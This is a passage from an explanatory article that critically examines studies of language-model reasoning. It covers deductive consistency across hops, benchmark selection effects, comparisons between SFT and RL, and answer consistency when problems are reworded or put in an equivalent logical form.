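| Phi-4 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
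| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

All six models were less accurate at five hops than at one, with drops ranging from 4 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B to 26 for Llama-3-8B. A model that makes occasional mistakes will always lose some accuracy over more hops, because a result counts as wrong under deductive consistency even if the only mistake came earlier. But all six models did better at five hops than accumulated errors alone would predict.

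In one of the study's examples, Max gets 53 model trains every birthday and 18 every Christmas for 16 years, and his parents then give him double the number he has. Llama-3-8B correctly worked out that he had 1,136 trains, but doubled this to 2,268 instead of 2,272. It then added 1,136 and 2,268 correctly, which gave a final answer of 3,404 instead of 3,408. A single arithmetic error made both of its last two results wrong.

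Pandey and colleagues concluded that early errors couldn't explain the decay, because models usually get the first hop right. But Llama-3.3-70B got it wrong 11% of the time, and those errors would carry over into any later hop that uses the result. The model then lost between 3% and 8% of its remaining accuracy at each later hop. If its reasoning got worse as the chain grew, those losses should have been larger than the first. All six models lost the most at the first hop.

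Consistency may have fallen more slowly than the simple calculation predicts partly because some steps, like Yasna's 42 days, don't depend on the ones before. Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never errs on two thirds of the problems and gets each step right 67% of the time on the rest. It would score 0.89 at one hop and 0.71 at five, the same as Llama-3.3-70B, even though its reliability at each step of a given problem stayed the same. Llama-3.3-70B's scores could therefore arise without any loss of ability along the chain, though this example doesn't prove that they did.

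Errors may also depend on one another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models tracking a changing state made errors 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Over five steps, dependence of this size barely changes the chance of getting every step right, which is about 85% whether or not we allow for it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at a few decisive points in a text, so reliability depends more on the number of hard decisions than on length. That would fit the large loss at the first hop if the hardest part of a word problem is working out what to calculate. However, they infer this from other researchers' results and haven't measured it on a single benchmark.

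Each column also covers a different set of problems, since a short solution has no fifth hop. Pandey and colleagues left out hops with too few samples, but the five-hop figures may still be based on a fifth as many samples as the one-hop figures. Problems with long solutions are probably harder in other ways, which would make the decay look steeper than it is. Using the same long problems for all five hops would remove this effect.

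A clearer test would check each step against the model's own previous result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A step counted as right if the model added correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. By this standard, Max's trains would count as one error instead of two.

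Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, at least in models that answered without writing out their reasoning. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more incorrect answers they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. So seeing their own mistakes made these models more likely to make new ones, and errors built up faster than they would if accuracy per step stayed constant. Many of the smaller models also got somewhat worse as the task got longer, even when all the earlier answers were correct.

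Prompting models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes, but the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which were trained with RL to reason before each answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL made these models less likely to continue patterns in their context, or that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. In a related test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent. So any limit the DeduCE models had is not a fixed limit on how many simple steps a language model can carry out.

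Finding the right steps may be harder than carrying them out. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested eight reasoning models on problems written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. As the deductions got deeper, accuracy fell to chance for all eight models, for most of them beyond a depth of ten. It fell faster than small independent errors would explain. But the hardest problems were also about 62,000 tokens long, so some of the difficulty may have come from finding the relevant rules in so much text.

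### Do extra premises make no difference?

Pandey and colleagues' other main result is that consistency on GSM8K barely changed with the number of given steps. Llama-3.3-70B averaged between 0.79 and 0.80 whether it was given one step or five. Phi-4 fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and Llama-3-8B rose from 0.59 to 0.66.

These figures are well below the same models' first-hop consistency, so they must average over several hops. This partly brings back the problem that counting hops was meant to solve. School problems have few steps, so a model given five of them has only the nearest hops left, which are the easiest. Its average should therefore rise if extra premises do no harm. The results could be flat because reading more premises slightly lowers consistency, or because the longer problems are harder.

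SynDeduct avoids this difficulty because it has the same number of questions for each combination of given steps and hops. On SynDeduct, extra premises did affect some models.

| Model | 1 hop | 12 hops | 1 given step | 12 given steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-72B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the number of hops mattered more than the number of given steps, which matches Pandey and colleagues' general claim. For Llama-3-8B, the two mattered about equally. Qwen-2.5-Math-72B lost 60 points as the number of given steps rose from one to twelve, about twice what it lost as the number of hops rose from one to twelve. Pandey and colleagues note that longer inputs may have come close to the models' token limits. A question with more given steps also has its answer further along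 the chain, so the given steps may not be the only cause of the difference.

Some of these errors may not involve deduction. In the paper's sample solution to the Arvelo question, the model repeats meaningless statements at length and then correctly computes −32. Its last line gives the answer as −3, perhaps because the output was cut off before the final digit. A program that checks only the last line would mark the solution wrong.

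Pandey and colleagues also tested whether the way the given steps were written affected the models' scores. They rewrote "Yasna has 60 + 12 = 72 pages to read" in ordinary words, as a formal axiom about addition, and with the total before the sum. At the first hop, none of these changes lowered any model's score by more than about six points, and the researchers concluded that style explains little. But the effect was larger at later hops. At three hops, Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.76 with the original wording and 0.61 with the axioms. A 15-point drop from restating correct information is hard to explain if the model reasons only from the content of its premises, so on this point the data support the sceptical view better than the paper's summary does.

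### Were the original answers memorised?

On the original GSM8K problems, every model had a consistency of one at every hop. Pandey and colleagues take the contrast with the changed problems as a sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. However, the perfect scores largely result from how the problems were selected. The pipeline kept a problem only if the model had reached the right answer and the program reproduced each value in its solution, so solutions with errors never entered the comparison.

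This kind of selection can produce a gap without any memorisation. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving any version of any problem, and researchers keep only the problems whose original version it solved. Its accuracy will be 100% on the originals and 85% on the changed versions, even if it has never seen the benchmark. To measure memorisation, the researchers could instead choose problems without looking at how the tested models did on them, then compare accuracy on the original and changed versions.

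The selection also made the test easier in one respect. Every model in the comparison had solved all 165 original problems, so we would expect good results on new versions of the same difficulty. But the new versions were often harder. In one original problem, available on Hugging Face, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. The steps are 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 52 = 624. In DeduCE's version, he writes a 36-page letter to 71 friends 32 times a week, so the steps become 36 × 71 = 2,556, 2,556 × 32 = 81,792 and 81,792 × 52 = 4,253,184. By contrast, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges for GSM-Symbolic that were meant to stay close to the original values.

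Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of larger numbers alone. For each of 100 GSM8K problems, they made 50 versions with new numbers in each of six size ranges. To separate logical errors from arithmetic errors, they had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program that followed the same reasoning. If the program gave the right answer, the model had reasoned correctly but had miscalculated or miscopied a number. A manual check of 200 classifications found 197 correct.

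| Model | Type of error | Same number of digits | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic or copying | 1.9% | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| | Logical | 14.5% | 17.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic or copying | 0.4% | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| | Logical | 5.0% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic or copying | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| | Logical | 5.1% | 6.9% | 5.3% |

Replacing the numbers with new ones of the same length hardly hurt these three models' performance. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, made logical errors on 4% of the original problems and 5% of the same-length versions. Larger numbers hurt performance much more, mostly by causing arithmetic errors. So part of the drop on DeduCE's changed problems probably comes from the size of the numbers and would have appeared even if the models had never seen GSM8K.

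Larger numbers also led most of the models to choose the wrong method more often, so arithmetic mistakes don't explain all of the errors. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate of logical errors rose from 24% with same-length numbers to 39% with numbers in the millions. The correct method doesn't depend on how large the numbers are, so a general deductive reasoner should choose it just as often. But when Shrestha and colleagues sampled 48 solutions per problem from four of the models, including Gemma, at least one solution used correct logic about as often with the largest numbers as with the smallest, so these models could still find the correct method. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no clear rise in either kind of error.

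### What kinds of errors did the models make?

Pandey and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' errors into three types. Calculation errors include arithmetic slips and the wrong results that follow from them. Logical errors are misuses of a rule or formula. Understanding errors are false assumptions or statements that contradict something in the question. The researchers grouped the problems by how many of the changed versions a model had solved, from all to none, and reported the error rates for each group.

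Logical errors were the least common type for every model in every group. Calculation errors were the most common in the three models that were weaker by their overall error patterns (Llama-3-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen-2.5-Math-7B). In the other three, understanding errors were more common in 10 of the 15 groups. If the models' main weakness were applying rules of inference, we would expect more logical errors.

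GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable, however. It reported errors even in the group where the model had solved every version, including calculation errors at a rate of 0.61 for Llama-3-8B. Either the models had reached the right answers through faulty steps or GPT-4o reported errors that weren't there. One example suggests that the random numbers also caused problems for GPT-4o. Two vampires arrive in a village of 33 people, and every night each vampire turns 95 more people into vampires. Qwen-2.5-Math-72B calculated that there would be 18,432 vampires after two nights, and GPT-4o recorded a logical error because the village has too few people. The objection to the question is fair, but a program made from the original solution would presumably also ignore the population and accept 18,432 as correct.

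Ambiguous wording caused other apparent errors. Given "My brother is twice more older than me", the models calculated the brother's age as twice the speaker's. Pandey and colleagues count this as a logical error because they take the sentence to mean three times the speaker's age, though many people would take it to mean twice.

In a later version of the study for the ICML machine-learning conference, Pandey and colleagues added ProntoQA, another reasoning dataset, and again found that the number of given steps made little difference. They also reported that fine-tuning and tool use reduced some types of errors but didn't eliminate the decay. The remaining decay shows that arithmetic isn't the only problem, but it doesn't show that models have a special difficulty with long chains, since any remaining errors will still accumulate.

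The understanding errors are the best evidence for the sceptical view. When Phi-4 solved the problem about James's letters, it multiplied 36 pages by 71 friends and 52 weeks to get 132,912, but left out that he writes 32 times a week. Pandey and colleagues also saw errors on problems with odd premises, such as a week of 97 days. In a deduction, the conclusion has to follow from the premises as stated, even when one looks like a misprint. A model that assumes seven days is relying on what is usually true of weeks, and it could make the same kind of mistake with an unusual definition in a contract.

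## Did the deductive consistency study show that fine-tuning teaches only patterns?

Pandey and colleagues claim that SFT and RL enhance task-specific patterns, not general deduction. They base this on four pairs of models, in which one model represents further training and the other represents the model without it. If they are right, the trained model should beat its partner on changed GSM8K problems, which resemble problems it was trained on, but not on the long artificial chains of SynDeduct. The published figures don't show this, and those for one pair almost certainly contain a labelling error.

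### The four comparisons

Two pairs represent RL, each comparing one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The other two pairs represent SFT, comparing models that DeepSeek-AI distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Qwen and Llama models are all instruction-tuned versions. In the table, the second model in each pair represents further training.

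| Pair | Model | GSM8K, first hop | GSM8K, decay | SynDeduct, first hop | SynDeduct, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.915 | 0.234 | 0.687 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.916 | 0.173 | 0.567 | 0.027 |
| RL, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.888 | 0.162 | 0.546 | 0.043 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.843 | 0.119 | 0.208 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.851 | 0.061 | 0.208 | 0.021 |
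| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.847 | 0.196 | 0.542 | 0.038 |
| SFT, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.853 | 0.201 | 0.847 | 0.021 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.837 | 0.249 | 0.739 | 0.031 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that RL reduced decay and hardly changed first-hop consistency on GSM8K, but drastically lowered it on SynDeduct. Their reported figures fit this fairly well, although the 7B model also lost 4.5 points on GSM8K.

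The deductive consistency study reports that SFT lowered consistency and worsened decay on both datasets, but one of its results doesn't fit that summary. On SynDeduct, the distilled Qwen model's first-hop consistency was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the model it was paired with. In the other three SFT comparisons, the distilled model's first-hop consistency was lower by 0.4, 1.7 and 10.8 percentage points.

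It is also unclear what the training improved. On the familiar GSM8K problems, no trained model's first-hop consistency was more than 0.2 points above that of the model it was paired with. The only improvement there was lower decay in the two RL pairs, which also had lower decay on SynDeduct. An improvement on both datasets would be evidence against the claim that training teaches only task-specific patterns, so the argument depends on what the decay figures mean.

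### Why a weak model shows little decay

The decays reported for GSM8K and SynDeduct can't be compared directly, because only the GSM8K decays are scaled to the whole range of hops. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, lost 4.7 points per hop on GSM8K and 5.7 on SynDeduct, yet its reported decay on SynDeduct is about a quarter of the one on GSM8K.

With consistency *D<sub>l</sub>* at *l* hops, the loss per hop over twelve hops is

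$$\text{Loss per hop} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{12}(6.5-l)\,D_l}{143}$$

The last three columns below are this reference's calculations from the paper's appendix. The share kept is consistency at the later hop divided by consistency at the first hop.

| Model on SynDeduct | 1 hop | 3 hops | 6 hops | 9 hops | 12 hops | Loss per hop | Kept at 6 hops | Kept at 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
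| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.024 | 60% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 45% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.014 | 29% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.037 | 42% | 12% |

The recalculated losses are somewhat smaller than the reported decays for all five models. The same calculation on GSM8K, scaled to five hops, reproduces the published figures for both 72B models, so Pandey and colleagues may have used a different method or different data for SynDeduct.

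Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the lowest decay in the table and the worst results. Its consistency starts at 0.21, so it can lose at most 21 points, while a model that starts at 0.55 can lose 55. If consistency never rises above its first-hop value *c*, the formula gives the highest decay when consistency stays at *c* for six hops and then drops to zero. That maximum is 18*c*/143, or about 0.126*c*. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it is 0.026, below its general-purpose partner's decay of 0.037, so after scoring 0.21 at the first hop, the model was bound to show less decay than its partner, however badly it did afterwards. If it had got every later step wrong, its decay would have been only 0.008 per hop, which would look like the best result in the study.

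Measuring the share of first-hop consistency that each model kept avoids this problem and reverses two of the study's conclusions about the 7B models. In the RL pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept a smaller share than its partner and was less accurate at every hop. In the SFT pair, the distilled model kept a larger share than its partner and was more accurate at every hop. Its decay was higher because it started with higher first-hop consistency.

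### A real advantage on long chains

The lower decay reflects a real difference in the 72B pair. Qwen2.5-Math-72B started 12 points behind the general model but overtook it at five hops. At twelve hops, it got 31 out of 120 correct, compared with 5 for the general model.

Most of this advantage came from questions with few given steps. With one given step, Qwen2.5-Math-72B's consistency averaged 0.80 across the twelve hop counts, against 0.37 for the general model. The published standard errors of these averages, 0.014 and 0.074, imply standard deviations across hop counts of about 0.05 and 0.26. So when the mathematics model had to work out nearly everything itself, it did almost as well on long chains as on short ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had learned only patterns from school problems, since few of those require a dozen successive sums and differences.

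But when it was given nine or more steps, it scored slightly below the general model. Correct intermediate results should make a problem easier for a reasoner that can use them, so this model's skill at long chains didn't extend to continuing an answer that already began with many results.

On GSM8K, the 72B models were level at the first hop, and the mathematics model was 5.7 points ahead at the fifth (0.786 versus 0.729). The standard errors at the fifth hop are 0.058 and 0.020, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

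### A probable error in the Llama results

The results for Llama-3.3-70B and its distilled version are internally inconsistent. SynDeduct is balanced across hops and given steps, so a model's average over the twelve hop counts should equal its average over the twelve numbers of given steps. The two averages match to within rounding for the other six models in the appendix, but they are 0.675 and 0.633 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.605 and 0.646 for the distilled model.

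The appendix has one table for hops one to six and another for hops seven to twelve. Swapping the two models' rows in one of these tables makes the totals for both models agree to four decimal places, so swapped rows are very probably the explanation. The next table, which is also this reference's own calculation, shows the effect of the correction.

| | 1 hop | 6 hops | 7 hops | 12 hops | Loss per hop |
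|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, as printed | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, as printed | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| Corrected, curve A | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.039 |
| Corrected, curve B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.014 |

The apparent fall in Llama-3.3-70B's consistency from 0.85 to 0.61 thus joins the start of one model's curve to the end of the other's.

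Curve A probably belongs to the distilled model, though the arithmetic doesn't establish this. The table for hops seven to twelve and both tables for given steps assign it to that model, while only the table for hops one to six assigns it to Llama-3.3-70B, and a mistake in one table is more likely than the same mistake in three. If curve A is the distilled model's, SFT raised first-hop consistency from 0.74 to 0.85 but made it decay faster over longer chains. If the curves are reversed, SFT lowered first-hop consistency but greatly reduced the decay. Either way, SFT improved one measure and worsened the other, and the averages over all questions (0.646 and 0.633) are nearly the same. The SynDeduct results for both SFT pairs therefore contradict the statement that SFT lowered consistency and worsened decay.

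The GSM8K results give that statement more support. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 3.9 points per hop, while its counterpart lost only 1.2, although the two started with similar scores. The losses in the Llama pair were closer, at 5.0 points per hop for the distilled model and 4.0 for the original.

But GSM8K decay also depends heavily on which problems the researchers use. Each comparison includes only problems that all its models originally solved, so the set differs between comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears in three comparisons, with decays of 0.056, 0.061 and 0.119. That spread of 0.063 is larger than the difference between the two models in three of the four pairs, the exception being the distilled Qwen pair, with a difference of 0.134. Both models in a pair faced the same problems, so the differences between them aren't merely a result of comparing different sets, but another set might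 have given quite different results.

### What else differed between the models

Even with correct figures, the RL pairs could not show what RL does, because both models in each pair had gone through SFT and RL. The general-purpose models, which the study calls "base" counterparts, are not base models in the usual sense. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), their SFT used millions of examples, including mathematics and logical reasoning, and two stages of RL followed. *Large Language Models* (2025), a physics study that adapted a small Qwen2.5 model, summarises those stages as direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by GRPO with eight responses per question.

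The training of the mathematics models differed even at the pretraining stage. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that they continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text. They then applied SFT on about 2.5 million written solutions, plus others that used a Python interpreter, and finally GRPO. For RL, they used a learned reward model and kept only questions that the SFT model had answered correctly in two to five of eight attempts. The difference between Qwen2.5-Math-72B and Qwen2.5-72B therefore combines the effects of extra pretraining, different SFT and different RL.

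The extra pretraining alone may have made a large difference. Before any SFT or RL, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model scored 91.6% on GSM8K. Qwen2-72B, a general model from the previous generation with ten times as many parameters, scored 89.5%. Comparing two models that differ in such pretraining therefore can't show how much RL contributed.

The SFT data could also explain the mathematics models' lower decay on GSM8K without any contribution from RL. Yang and colleagues included problems from the GSM8K training set and synthetic problems developed from existing ones, so a changed GSM8K problem is close to what the models practised in SFT.

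Another difference is context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Yang and colleagues used a context of 4,096 tokens in the extra pretraining and in SFT, whereas the general Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. When *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the short context cut off many responses. A SynDeduct prompt fills part of the context with instructions and a list of 60 quantities, so some solutions may also have run out of room. This is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-72B's 60-point drop between one and twelve given steps. Each given step adds only a sentence or two, so the limit would matter only if the model's solutions were already close to it.

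The SFT pairs have a different problem. The study compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but DeepSeek-AI trained the distilled model from the base version. Both models therefore come from the same base model. One had SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the other had Alibaba's SFT followed by RL. The pair is thus a rough comparison of SFT alone with SFT plus RL, and the model without RL did far better on SynDeduct. That result can't be credited to SFT as a method, because the solutions came from different teachers and the distilled model's teacher was much stronger.

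The distilled model's result helps to explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so badly on SynDeduct. Both models started from the same base model, which was trained on a trillion tokens of mathematics, but the distilled model averaged 0.24 over the twelve hops, about the same as the 0.23 of the general Qwen2.5-7B. Either Alibaba's later training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B worse at problems in an unfamiliar format, or the extra pretraining weakened an ability that distillation restored. The first explanation would support the sceptical view, at least for this model. Testing the mathematical base model on SynDeduct would help to decide between them, but the study didn't include it.

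R1-Distill-Llama-70B did start from the model the study compared it with, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-AI made it using only SFT. This is the cleanest of the four comparisons, although it is also the one with the apparent labelling error. The result still concerns only one kind of SFT, because the fine-tuning data came from a teacher model that had itself gone through alternating SFT and RL stages, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes. The study can't show what SFT on solutions written by people or by a weaker model would have done.

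The test format may also have put the distilled models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-AI trained them to reason at length before presenting a solution, but DeduCE starts their reply with the first few lines of a finished solution. The models may have continued in that style and skipped their usual reasoning, so a drop in consistency could reflect the unfamiliar format rather than weaker deduction.

### Later versions and a fairer experiment

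Pandey and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning in the abstract of the study's earlier workshop version. In the abstract of the later ICML version, they don't repeat the claim about task-specific patterns. They keep only the more modest finding that fine-tuning doesn't fully remove the decay, and they suggest using deductive consistency to find where fine-tuning would help most. They had already written in the April version that more work was needed on how far such training generalises.

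Nobody appears to have published a replication of the four comparisons or a reply to them. The Prolog experiment by Alnegheimish and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. It tested finished models, so it can't show whether their training helped, harmed or made no difference.

A fairer experiment would train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RLVR on the same problems, and leave a third copy unchanged. Ideally, it would use two SFT copies, one trained on a stronger teacher's solutions and the other on the base model's own correct solutions, to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the method. All copies would need the same context length and output limit. Repeating the training several times for each method would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

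Some existing work already meets part of this standard. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B with the 7,500 training questions of the MATH benchmark, so the difference in training between the original and final models is known. Because small models can be sensitive to the prompt, it also tested three prompt formats and used the best one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* applied RL to the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model with about 8,000 MATH problems, and found that GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, reached similar accuracy. Measuring deductive consistency before and after such a run would isolate the effect of RL far better than comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a general model.

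Researchers should correct the flaws in problem selection and step scoring discussed earlier, and they should report consistency at each number of hops. A single decay figure can make a weak model look good because its consistency starts low and has little room to fall.

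## Do trained models answer the same when only the wording or logical form changes?

New numbers can make a problem harder, which complicates the results from GSM-Symbolic and DeduCE. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a problem's meaning and changing only its wording or logical form. In logic, "If the valve is open, the pump runs" means the same as "If the pump is not running, the valve is not open" and "The valve is not open, or the pump runs". A model that reasons from the meaning of its premises should give the same answer whichever version it is given.

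Reformulation consistency is how often a model gives the same final answer to two equivalent versions of a problem that differ only in wording or logical form. Deductive consistency instead checks the steps within one solution. Reformulation consistency is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it is also easy to misread because two wrong answers can agree.

### Why agreement alone is not enough

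A model can answer consistently because it makes little use of the rules, as a model that answers "true" to every question does. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) tested a version of BERT that solved all of their original logic problems and all the problems in which they had rewritten the rules in several equivalent ways. But when they deleted a rule that the deduction needed, which changed the correct answers, it solved only 29.5%.

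A model can also give different answers to two wordings of a question when the change in wording has no effect. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so even the same question can get different answers on two runs. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, two independent answers will differ with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A rewording that had no effect would therefore appear to change the answer 32% of the time.

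For a set of *M* yes/no questions, where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the model gets question *i* right, the expected disagreement between two runs is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} 2\,q_i(1-q_i)$$

The baseline disagreement between repeated answers to the same question depends on how the errors are spread as well as how many there are. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly has an expected disagreement of 32%. A model that always gets the same four fifths of the questions right and the rest wrong has the same accuracy but an expected disagreement of zero. Researchers therefore can't calculate the baseline from accuracy and have to measure it by asking the unchanged question more than once.

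In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a statistically indistinguishable 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Without the paraphrase baseline, the first result could be mistaken for sensitivity to gender.

Some researchers try to remove the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which answers still varied between identical requests. Even when answers don't vary, repeated runs can hide how uncertain the model was. If two answers are almost equally probable, the model will give the same one every time it gets the same prompt, but a trivial change to the prompt may switch it to the other.

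A model's accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which problems it solves, because gains and losses can cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question at temperature zero. Qwen3-4B solved 90.8% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 90.7% by majority vote across the versions. Yet the majority result differed from the original result on 5.7% of problems, and the versions didn't all have the same result on 23%. Larger Qwen3 models and long chains of thought made results more consistent, but neither eliminated the differences.

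*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) keeps consistent mistakes from earning credit by scoring rewording only on questions that the model first answered correctly. It scores agreement between repeated runs separately. That agreement correlated strongly with accuracy (0.93 across 28 combinations of model and dataset), so a more accurate model will usually look more consistent as well. The rewording score still needs a baseline, because choosing questions this way can produce a drop even if rewording has no effect, as in the deductive consistency study.

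### Rewriting rules in an equivalent logical form

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on this measure in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. Their problems give facts and rules about a person and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In one, Aurora studies cinema and doesn't collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema appreciates film history, and if Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. So she contributes to film preservation.

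They kept the facts and the question the same and rewrote the rules using three standard equivalences.

| Equivalence | Logical form | Aurora's second rule, rewritten (simplified here) |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | p → q becomes ¬p ∨ q | It is not the case that she collects videodisks or likes film history, or she contributes |
| Double negation | p becomes ¬¬p | If it is not the case that she fails to either collect videodisks or like film history, she contributes |
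| De Morgan's laws | p ∨ q becomes ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q) | If she does not both fail to collect videodisks and fail to like film history, she contributes |

A fourth set, called Mixed, used a randomly chosen equivalence at each step of the deduction. On this set, three strong models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B) changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. For this set, Liu and colleagues measured a baseline by comparing two runs on the original problems. The share of changed answers was about 20 percentage points higher after the rewriting than in this baseline, which was only 2.6% for Qwen3-Next. Listing the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's accuracy on the Mixed set rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen3-Next's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

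To rule out the possibility that the rewritten problems are just harder to read, Liu and colleagues compared rewritten sets with each other. Qwen3-Next changed 19.2% of its answers between the Mixed and material implication sets. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right, so neither set was much harder than the other. They conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence.

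The comparison doesn't fully support this, because two equally confusing texts would also produce changes in both directions. The 2.6% baseline came from the original problems, on which Qwen3-Next was more accurate, and its answers may vary more from run to run on the rewritten ones. Repeated runs on both versions would show whether they do. Some of the changed answers may also come from ambiguous English. In the material implication example, a reader could apply "it is not the case that" to the whole sentence, which would then mean that Aurora doesn't contribute.

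Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,500 problems with ordinary if–then rules. They used SFT on written reasoning, and PPO and GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. They tested each model on 900 new problems in the original form and in the rewritten forms, which they had not used in training.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a decision diagram for each problem, a method they call LoGIST. The diagram is a graph that checks basic statements one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at "true" or "false". Logically equivalent sets of rules produce identical diagrams if the order is the same, however different their wording. A small neural network turns the diagram into a vector, which the language model can use while it reads the text.

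The table shows results on the original and Mixed sets. The last two columns are calculated from the first three, assuming that every changed answer was right on one version and wrong on the other. They are approximate because a model could also switch between two wrong answers.

| Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Mixed | Changed answers | Right on both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
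| SFT | 68.3% | 63.5% | 19.0% | 56% | 25% |
| PPO | 71.0% | 61.8% | 30.6% | 51% | 18% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 62.7% | 37.1% | 48% | 15% |
| SFT with diagrams | 69.3% | 65.1% | 15.8% | 59% | 25% |
| PPO with diagrams | 70.8% | 64.2% | 13.9% | 61% | 26% |
| GRPO with diagrams | 73.0% | 66.8% | 16.6% | 62% | 22% |

Without diagrams, the GRPO model changed nearly twice as many answers as the SFT model, and the SFT model was also the most consistent on each of the other three rewritten sets. But the three models' accuracy on the Mixed set differed by less than two points. About half of the SFT model's advantage over GRPO in consistency came from repeating the same mistakes. The SFT model was right on both versions of roughly 56% of problems and wrong on both versions of 25%, compared with 48% and 15% for GRPO.

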